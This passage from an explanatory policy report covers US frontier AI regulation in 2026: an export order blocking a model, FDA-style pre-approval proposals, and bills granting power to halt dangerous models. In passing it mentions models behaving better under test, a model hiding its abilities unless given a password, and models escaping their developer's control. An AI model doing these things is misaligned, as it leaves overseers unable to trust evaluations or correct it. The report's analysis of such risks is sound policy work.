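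The members wanted a reply by 26 June. Some answers came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the export bureau, testified to another House committee. He said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Commerce can issue an "is informed" letter, a more drastic tool, without their sign-off. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, but would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

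He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. That makes the review much less voluntary than the order's text suggests, because a developer that declines it might then receive a letter.

### Does discretion invite favouritism?

In May, before the order, Castro argued in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that technical decisions become political once a release needs government permission. For example, he thought Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial models. He also warned that restrictions on American developers would leave foreign models available, and some of Fable's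 customers did turn to Chinese ones.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Cato dislikes drug-style approval too, but argues that a formal regulator at least has to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and hear appeals. In June, Anthropic had to bargain in private, without knowing what would count as safe enough.

There is some evidence of favouritism, but it isn't conclusive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners that month. OpenAI did so without a formal order, though it objected to such a process becoming the norm. Lutnick and the treasury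 secretary, Scott Bessent, helped to settle the dispute with Anthropic. Without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether officials treated Anthropic as they would have treated any other company, and officials who acted in good faith can't prove it.

In the government's defence, Just Security notes that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have had no option except one-off private orders. Anthropic, Cato and Rozenshtein all concluded that Congress should write a proper framework, but they want different ones. Anthropic accepts a power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and "grounded in technical facts", while Cato wants limits only on significant risks and firm checks on regulators. Several 2026 bills in Congress would create emergency powers with stated triggers.

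### Testing agreements and the White House accord

Castro's alternative was more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed to such testing in 2024, when the office was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* mentions Google and Microsoft. Under these agreements the government can examine a model, but the developer decides whether to release it.

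Fable shows why testing alone may not be enough. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. The Commerce Department still blocked the model three days after release. Good test results did not protect the company because nobody had agreed what results would be good enough.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. In the one-page document, the companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check their controls, bring in an outside evaluator, and put an independent board committee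 in charge of oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. It also doesn't make release depend on the evaluator's findings. The accord might still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

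The accord did not limit Commerce's export powers, so the department could send another letter at any time. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role. After its first meeting, Clayton said it had agreed on "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its reported charter also includes the question of whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who later co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, doubted that the Force would produce concrete protections.

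## Could frontier AI be approved as new drugs are?

Before the dispute over Fable 5, nobody had settled what evidence would show that a model was safe enough to release. Drug makers rarely face that problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees their tests and reviews the results before it allows a drug onto the market. Gary Marcus in 2023 and Kevin Hassett in 2026 both cited the FDA as an example for AI.

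### How drug approval works

A company cannot legally sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval. To get it, the company has to prove that the drug is safe and that it works.

Congress developed this rule in steps, usually after a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell note that a law of 1906 only let officials inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, recounts that the medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, which was closer to a notice-and-objection rule than to the FDA's current approval process. In 1962, after thalidomide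 had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and made companies prove that their drugs worked.

A drug company starts by testing a compound on animals. It then asks the FDA for permission to test the compound on people, and the agency takes up to 30 days to consider the request. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients, sometimes thousands of them. One phase can last from a few months to four years, and the whole series can take a decade. The company then files everything in a new drug application, and the FDA has 6 to 10 months to decide. It may consult a committee of outside experts, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.

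After approval, the FDA can still require further trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, change the label and take the drug off the market.

Drug approval makes companies produce evidence they would not otherwise gather, because trials are expensive and may end a product's development. Economic models suggest that approval also leads firms to follow the regulator's methods more closely. Carpenter and Ezell, who draw on these models, add that the main cost of approval is the trials, not the agency's decision.

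Companies are less diligent once they have approval. The FDA asked for 85 follow-up studies of drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. An AI regulator that approves a model on the promise of later tests should expect something similar.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because several conditions hold. Regulators know what the product is, who makes it and how to measure its risks. They can also see whether a company has run its tests or is selling something in secret. Carpenter and Ezell find most of these conditions missing or weak for frontier AI, though they allow that this could change.

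The pill on sale is the same as the pill in the trial, but an AI model can change after it is approved. Its developer can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a smaller set of examples, or connect it to software that lets it do more. Customers can often do the same. The regulator then has to decide which changes need a new approval. Review would never end if every change needed one, but if few did, the model in use might soon differ from the one that passed. Evidence is also harder to pool. Officials can learn a good deal about a drug from thousands of patients who take the same molecule, but they may not learn much about any one version of a model from incidents involving many altered versions.

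An AI model can also be dangerous before release, because someone can steal it or build a similar one, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators should also require approval for large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centres that hold the models.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows the odds of harm. Doctors have known for decades that drugs can damage the liver, and they have tests and statistics for it. Nobody has comparable data on how often a model will help to build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Following the economist Frank Knight, Carpenter and Ezell call it uncertainty when people can list the possible events but can't give their odds. They think AI may be worse than that, because people can't complete the list. Regulators can set a numerical limit when they understand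 a risk. *Certified Safe* cites US rules for commercial space launches, which cap the expected number of casualties at 0.0001, but no one could calculate that number for a chatbot.

Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave, finds the dangers that the testers have already imagined. Similarly, none of the stress tests that bank regulators ran before the 2008 crisis included a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike drugs, some models may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

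The last mismatch is that AI can harm people who have never used it. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, but an attacker with a model's help could start an epidemic. A cautious early release is therefore less like a clinical trial, because the harm might not stay within the test group. The potential for spread also limits what one country can achieve alone. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common rules across countries would matter much more for AI than for medicines.

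The FDA gets a lot of outside help enforcing drug law. Insurers generally pay only for recognised drugs, and doctors can lose their licences. In banking, US agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. Frontier AI has no such network, though training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and money, which officials could learn to track. Carpenter and Ezell rank weak enforcement and the lack of accepted warning signs for catastrophe as the two greatest obstacles to approving frontier AI this way.

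### What AI regulators could borrow

The FDA had no veto over most drugs in 1906, and it needed advances in pharmacology and statistics before it could use a veto well. Carpenter and Ezell see a similar path for AI, in which regulators could first learn from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, what goes wrong and how to measure it. The incident reports that California now collects might be a beginning, although the state's definition of an incident leaves out many near misses.

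AI regulators could also use stand-in measures, as the FDA does. The FDA often approves a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting years to see whether patients live longer. An AI regulator might likewise test whether a model can copy itself onto another computer, long before any model has escaped. But a stand-in may predict the actual harm poorly, and experts still argue about how well stand-ins work in medicine.

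Europe's experience with drug regulation offers some hope for international rules. European countries used to demand less evidence from drug companies than the United States did. They moved towards American standards instead of pulling them down, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two.

If regulators learn gradually, someone has to suffer from the early mistakes. Congress acted in 1938 because a poisoned medicine had killed about a hundred people. Carpenter and Ezell concede that an AI disaster might be hard to recover from, which could justify strict rules from the start. So the harms that best justify requiring approval are also the most dangerous to learn about from experience.

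### A full design for approving models

*Certified Safe* is more hopeful. It proposes a Federal AI Administration, probably inside the Energy Department, and bases most of its procedure on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. Only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would go through the whole process.

| Stage | What the developer supplies | What the regulator does before the next stage |
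|---|---|---|
| Planning | The amount of computation it expects to use | Decides whether the project is large enough to cover |
| Before training | Model design, training data, timetable, predicted abilities, safety measures and secure data centres | Authorises training |
| Training | Test results from saved versions of the model, and a plan of experiments | Agrees the release requirements and the plan, and receives the finished model |
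| Testing | Results and arguments for each requirement | Issues a card stating where and how the company may deploy the model |
| After release | Further tests and incident reports | Inspects, and can fine the company or withdraw approval |

Before training, the developer would have to predict how capable the model will be at several points during the run. If a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through, the regulator could pause training. Developers would have reason to predict accurately because guessing too low risks a pause and guessing too high means expensive safeguards.

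The central document is a list of requirements that together would make the model safe enough for a particular use. A model for the developer's own staff might face fewer requirements than one for the public. The regulator would have full access to the model and would repeat a secret sample of the developer's experiments. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could change it or ask for approval of a narrower use. The developer and regulator would agree on the requirements and tests while the model was still training, which would save some of the time that drug companies lose between stages.

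*Certified Safe* also grades the obstacles and calls five of them "deep". Two concern the tests, since nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or prove that a model meets each one. A third is secret deployment, especially inside the company. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and researchers have shown that a model can hide its abilities unless it receives a password.

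The fourth problem is the computing threshold. According to a forecast that *Certified Safe* cites, a model as capable as one at the threshold would cost more than $150 million to train in 2024, but only $1 million in 2028. The regulator would have to lower the threshold to catch every dangerous model, which would increase its workload. The last problem is the risk that the United States would lose its lead in AI because of extra months of testing. *Certified Safe* assumed that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years, but by May 2026 Castro was describing development cycles of months.

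*Certified Safe* therefore lists work that has to be done before the scheme begins. The urgent tasks are to improve model evaluations, start writing down the conditions for release, and get better at detecting large training runs. By the start, the government would also need ways to reduce delay, protection for whistleblowers, a better filter for models than computing power alone, and strong security for company secrets.

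### A stricter plan and a milder bill

ControlAI would start licensing without waiting for most of that work. Besides the training licence, it wants a licence for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would also have to check who their customers are and track their hardware. A centre at that limit would need more than three years to carry out the 10²⁵ operations that trigger a training licence, so the rule would catch a developer that tried to split a training run among several smaller sites.

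Companies that build products on a licensed model would need a third licence, for which they would declare the product's purpose and industry. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one already licensed. This addresses Carpenter and Ezell's point that models change after release, but it would bring many ordinary software companies into the system.

ControlAI would also ban certain abilities, even in models below the computing threshold. AI would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its environment, or improve other AI systems. The last ban, read literally, would stop a company from using one model to help build the next. An expert board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The plan gives much less detail on how to measure these abilities, which Carpenter and Ezell consider the weakest point of drug-style approval.

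Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing in 2023 and introduced a milder bill in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

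In the terms of section one, the bill would create compulsory testing without a veto. The department would report the risks it found, but the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated could release the model anyway. The department might still cause delays, because releasing a model before answering its requests would be illegal. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post about the bill, calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" and notes that it provides no new money.

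The ban also covers only release outside the company, so a developer could still use a model internally, though it would have to take part in the programme. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing rules, and would update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The programme is close to the gradual learning that Carpenter and Ezell recommend, since it would collect test data before anyone had to decide what counted as a pass.

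The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, LegisLetter's page on the bill, *S. 2938*, still listed its latest action as referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The idea has other supporters, and a much broader draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes a section with the same name as the testing programme.

### What would a 90-day review be worth?

To illustrate the tradeoff between safety and delay, suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a review would cut that chance to 0.4%. The review would reduce the expected harm from $1 billion to $400 million, a benefit of $600 million. If it delays release by 90 days, the benefit is about $6.7 million per day of delay. Leaving aside the cost of the regulator's staff, the review is worthwhile if each day of delay costs society less than that.

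For comparison, a new model that would add $2 billion a year to its developer's sales would bring in about $5.5 million a day. Sales are only a rough guide to what society loses from a delay, but on these figures the benefits of the review would slightly exceed its costs. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Value of the review | Value per day of delay |
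|---|---|---|
| The original example | $600 million | $6.7 million |
| The chance of harm is 0.1% | $60 million | $0.7 million |
| The chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% | $3.03 billion | $33.7 million |
| The review removes only 20% of the chance | $200 million | $2.2 million |
| Half the harm would happen anyway through rivals' models | $300 million | $3.3 million |
| Weak tests and unreviewed rivals together | $100 million | $1.1 million |
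| The review adds only 30 days | $600 million | $20 million |

For someone torn between 0.1% and 10%, as in the third row, expected harm depends on the average, 5.05%, rather than on a compromise such as 1%. Not knowing the odds can therefore make review more valuable, because the higher estimate accounts for nearly all the expected harm. But this works only if someone can defend the 10%, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can give reliable odds.

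Officials can still calculate how likely harm must be for a review to be worth the delay. If delay costs $5.5 million a day, 90 days cost about $490 million, and the review pays for itself when the chance of harm is above roughly 0.8%. Officials would then only have to judge whether a model's risk is above that threshold. The threshold falls as the possible harm grows. For a $10 trillion disaster it would be just 0.008%, which is why people who worry about extinction tend to give little weight to the cost of delay.

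Weak tests do more damage than the fourth row shows. A review that catches a fifth of the danger is still useful unless the developer or its customers take approval as proof of safety and become less careful. An overly cautious regulator may also hold back safe models, a harm the table leaves out.

When rivals do not wait for approval, a review prevents less harm, because an attacker can use another company's model. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable. A delay also hurts the public less, since customers can use a rival's model in the meantime, but the developer may lose those customers for good, which can be very expensive. This problem would mostly disappear if every serious rival needed the same approval, but a US law would not bind a developer in China.

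### What drug regulation suggests about the objections

Large developers would probably gain an advantage. According to *Certified Safe*, drug companies with many products tend to get quicker decisions and need less evidence. This can happen without corruption, because officials already know how these companies work. *Certified Safe* argues that frontier AI is concentrated anyway. It cites a forecast that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2027, so few newcomers could afford one even without a regulator, and it suggests subsidies for those that can. That seems a fair answer for now, though a company trying to catch up would face the slowest reviews when delays would hurt it most.

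Fees might fund the subsidies. In 2024 the FDA got $2.4 billion of its $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety from the companies it regulates, and ControlAI wants to fund the regulator it proposes similarly. Fees can pay for faster reviews, but they make the regulator depend on the industry, which raises the risk of regulatory capture.

Drug startups can work within the approval system because the company that applies to the FDA need not be the one that discovered the drug. A small laboratory can pass a promising compound to a larger firm with the staff to handle trials. This keeps small companies inventing but leaves the big ones in control of sales. Most AI startups build on other companies' models and would not need approval under a rule for very large training runs. They would need it under ControlAI's product licences, and might need it under a fixed computing threshold if training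 costs fell as fast as the forecast in *Certified Safe* implies.

Open-weight models are much harder to regulate this way. The FDA relies on being able to change a label or withdraw a drug, and neither would work on a file that people have already copied. *Certified Safe* would have testers fine-tune such a model during the review, since its users could do the same. Fine-tuning can often remove safeguards, so an accurate test might fail every highly capable model, which would in effect ban publishing their weights. Supporters can answer that review before publication is the only chance to prevent the harm, though Castro's warning about foreign models applies here too. Drug law also has gaps, as people take unproven supplements and grow their own cannabis, but doctors and insurers keep most of the market inside the system. The nearest equivalent to them for AI may be the data centres that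 ControlAI wants to license, but these would not catch someone running a small model at home.

The evidence on whether approval agencies are slow is mixed. Castro says aircraft safety reviews take five to nine years. In drug development, most of the time goes on trials, because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients, and software tests don't need that wait. The FDA's own review takes less than a year. But its deadline has grown from 60 days in 1938 to as long as 10 months now, so a short deadline in a first AI law might not last. The regulator could also struggle to find staff, because only about 5% of Americans with doctorates in AI work for the government. None of these figures measures how many useful drugs the process delayed or discouraged, which is what critics care about most. A slow review would also hurt AI more than medicine, because a drug can sell for decades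 after a 10-month wait, while a model might be out of date before its review ended.

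## How would a power to block only dangerous models work?

The main alternative to requiring approval for every frontier model is to let developers release models without permission and give the government power to stop one when it has evidence of grave danger. This avoids delaying safe models to catch the few dangerous ones, but somebody has to notice a dangerous model and make the case against it, often after the public has started using it. Lawmakers and Anthropic both proposed versions of this power in 2026, and they disagreed mainly about whether an official or a judge should use it.

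### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The most detailed version is section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

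Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a significant part in harm above one of two thresholds. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", and the other is "more than $1,000,000,000 in damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
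- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or a user.

These thresholds are based on how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an epidemic that kills a million people, an average of 1,000 deaths. The secretary could act if 1 in 1,000 counts as "material", a word the bill doesn't define. Another model might have a 90% chance of enabling an attack that kills 40 people and injures nobody else. The secretary could not act on the basis of those deaths, however strong the evidence. Separate incidents aren't added together either, so a model that ran a thousand frauds costing $2 million each would cause $2 billion of losses without reaching the threshold.

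The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is not close. If a model on the market can already guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the risk is arguably present even if nobody is known to be planning an attack. A court might require more, because on this reading almost any existing catastrophic risk would be imminent and the word would add very little.

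The bill also excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form outside foundation models, which are broad, general-purpose AI models. A developer could therefore defend itself by pointing to a textbook, but probably not to a rival's chatbot. Anthropic made the second argument in June, when it showed that other models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic might still try that argument under this bill by claiming that a rival's chatbot makes the help "publicly available".

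### Provisional and final orders

The secretary would normally act in two steps, starting with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer usually gets notice first and a chance to fix the problem and argue its side. The secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent, but must then explain why in writing. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

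The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and must make a written finding with facts and reasons. If the secretary has published test methods relevant to the risk, the department must apply them and attach the results. The secretary must also consult a new under secretary for AI security, but does not need that official's agreement. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

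Orders can stop training and internal use as well as release, so the secretary could have used one against an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. The secretary could also issue a narrow order that blocks a model's answers about viruses until the developer installs a better filter, or that keeps the model available only to vetted laboratories. The export letter of June 2026 restricted access by nationality, which has no obvious connection with the danger of hacking. An order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

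Every order must state the criteria for lifting it. The secretary must lift it once the developer meets those criteria or the risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who breaks one wilfully could also face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

### Who checks the secretary?

A developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The department would have to hand over all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the secretary could choose the hearing officer and would make the final decision, so the department that blocked the model would also decide whether the block was justified.

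Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, it seems no court would ever rule on the evidence for it. Fable was offline for less than three weeks in June, so one provisional order could have covered the entire ban without a judge reviewing it.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only on the usual grounds for agency decisions, for example that it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under this standard, judges mostly ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, not whether they would have made the same choice.

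Congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days. The secretary would have to publish final orders and renewals, with redactions, but not provisional orders.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit applies only when that risk is a substantial part of the government's reason, so it might not block letters like the one Anthropic received from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which cited military-intelligence use. A future secretary could cite the same reason, and a court would have to decide whether it was the real one.

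### Anthropic's draft: ask a judge first

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Anthropic did not initially publish the text, so most of what outsiders know comes from the press. According to the news outlet CNA, the draft uses the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but has a shorter list of dangers, which includes biological weapons but no others. A model that helped someone make nerve gas would apparently not be covered.

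The larger difference is who acts first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary stops the model and the developer then argues for its return. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until the Commerce Department persuades a federal judge in Washington to block it. No other department or official could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, which it had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The spokesperson said developers would have to test their most powerful models, tell the public what they find, submit the models to independent evaluation and run a robust security programme, while the government could "block or deter dangerous deployments". Charlie Bullock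 of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

### The Senate draft: a duty of care

In September, Senate Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would put a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

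In negligence law, a duty of care requires people to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. New York's abandoned ban on unreasonable risk had a similar standard, but the state would have had to go to court after a breach. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the draft that senators were considering might let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. A developer would then need to have its evidence ready before anyone had found a specific danger, which brings the draft a little closer to an approval requirement than the other two.

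Much was still undecided, including how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any deal must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the talks were about biological or nuclear threats.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the three had become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party and that the House sent it to two committees on the day of its introduction. The balance between the parties may not last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would let stricter state laws stand and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors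 with little human involvement. The details of section 8 could still change, because Trahan published an outline on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft when the press described it, and the reports named no sponsor. The Senate bill had seemed closer to being introduced. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it as early as the following week, but in mid-October The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* still described it as a draft. Also in October, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

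Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Thune and Cruz will no longer set the Senate's agenda. In the House, Frank Pallone is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the main say over the FRONTIER Act, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

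### One dangerous model under three proposals

Suppose a large developer has released a model that people use through its servers. On day 0, the developer's independent evaluator finds that the model can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen, using knowledge that isn't publicly available. The evaluator considers the risk imminent.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The duty applies only if the developer's safeguards are too weak for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the evaluator, not the secretary, has to weigh the two. If the finding overturns an earlier clean report, the evaluator must also send a supplementary report to the developer and the under secretary within seven days. The secretary could therefore know four days before the developer is formally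 notified, though the evaluator would probably call the developer at once.

If the referral arrives on day 3, the secretary could serve a provisional order that day, effective immediately. The developer would have until day 13 to ask for a hearing. If it waited until then, the secretary would have until day 43 to decide, and the provisional order would lapse on day 48. A final order issued on day 47 would run to day 137, and a judge could examine the evidence only after day 47. But the secretary is not required to act, and could leave the model running if they doubted the evaluator or wanted to protect an American company.

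Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours from the end of its assessment to notify Commerce, so the department might also learn on day 3. It would then have to prepare a case and persuade a judge that the risk is foreseeable, imminent and large enough. The press reports include no deadline for either step. If each took a week, the model would be blocked on day 17. That could happen much sooner, since federal judges can issue emergency orders within hours, or later if the judge wanted to hear rival experts. The developer might also withdraw the model voluntarily before then.

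The Senate draft is too vague to put dates on this process. Before day 0, the secretary might have asked the developer to prove it had taken reasonable steps, and spotted the weakness that way. Once someone had found the danger, the government could block the model, and the developer would have to sue to lift the block.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce learns | By day 3, from the evaluator | By day 3, from the evaluator | Not settled |
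| Who can stop the model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge | The government |
| What must come first | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Proof that satisfies the judge | A judgement that the model is unsafe |
| The model stops | Day 3 at the earliest if the evaluator uses all 72 hours | Day 17, if Commerce and the judge take a week each | No timetable |
| A court examines the evidence | After a final order, issued by day 48 | Before the model stops | After the block, if the developer sues |

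The two weeks between day 3 and day 17 matter because a user needs only an afternoon to save a set of instructions. But the wait before day 0 may matter more. The FRONTIER Act requires ongoing assessment and a report at least every six months, not a test before each release, so the evaluator might find the problem months after launch. An approval requirement would force earlier testing, but testers could still miss the problem, so an approval scheme would also need an emergency power.

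None of this would help much if the developer had published the model's weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, but not a stranger who downloaded the model on day minus 30.

### Does "imminent" come too late?

Critics of Anthropic's draft object that its thresholds are too high. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the approach lax, and The News International describes the figures as high standards. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures, can reply that its power covers training and internal use, so the secretary can act before a release or an attack.

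That reply assumes the secretary will find out that a model is dangerous. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need the kind of evaluator in the pathogen example. A smaller company could train an equally dangerous model, and no outsider would have to check for the danger. The bill also lets Commerce raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If training becomes as cheap as *Certified Safe* expects, developers could train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the secretary could not issue an order against those models.

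Developers would also have less incentive to test than under an approval rule, since a firm that can release a model unless someone proves it dangerous may prefer not to find out whether it is. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a related point in the summer, before Anthropic's draft became public. Truthout quotes her as saying that the risks won't go away without interventions that change companies' incentives to test and to fix what they find. Mandatory evaluators partly change those incentives for the largest companies.

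Models in doubt stay on the market under a blocking power, and they may be common, because tests for catastrophic risk are still crude.

### What the high bar protects against

The events of June are the best argument for a demanding standard. Under either bill, Lutnick could not have cited a military risk without explaining it. The FRONTIER Act would have made him describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", set out the conditions for lifting the order and show Anthropic his evidence if it asked for a hearing. He would also have had to argue that a jailbreak could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, when by Anthropic's account it had turned up a few minor flaws.

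The FRONTIER Act protects developers less in the first 45 days, when the secretary needs only a preliminary determination and the courts can't examine the evidence. If a model earns $5.5 million a day, an unjustified provisional order could cost its developer about $250 million in sales over that period. The judge in Anthropic's proposal would prevent that loss, but a dangerous model would keep running during the court case.

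If a pause costs $250 million and would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe, it is worth the risk of being mistaken whenever the chance of that catastrophe is above 0.25%. Short orders cost less than long ones, so a low bar is easier to defend for them, and the FRONTIER Act's two steps reflect this. The Act's weak point is that it lacks an early outside check. Congress could let the secretary stop a model at once but require a judge to confirm the order within a few days, which would address most of the objections on both sides.

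### A bill written by a company it would regulate

The News International points out that Anthropic would be subject to its own bill. The company would also benefit from some of the terms. A rule that only a judge can stop a model, at the request of a single department, would have protected it in June. The shorter list of dangers would also limit what the government could act on.

The thresholds give less reason for suspicion, because California had already written the same ones, 50 people and $1 billion, into law in 2025, and the FRONTIER Act used them in July. Anthropic defends the draft as a set of "sensible policies". Bullock, who doesn't work for a developer, found it reasonable overall but preferred the House bill.

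Truthout also objects that AI companies could pay the evaluators who judge them. The draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness because developers would also choose and hire their evaluators, though Commerce could revoke the licence of an evaluator that approved unsafe models. Under both, the first warning about a dangerous model may have to come from an evaluator the developer is paying.

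## Should the expert body advise or decide?

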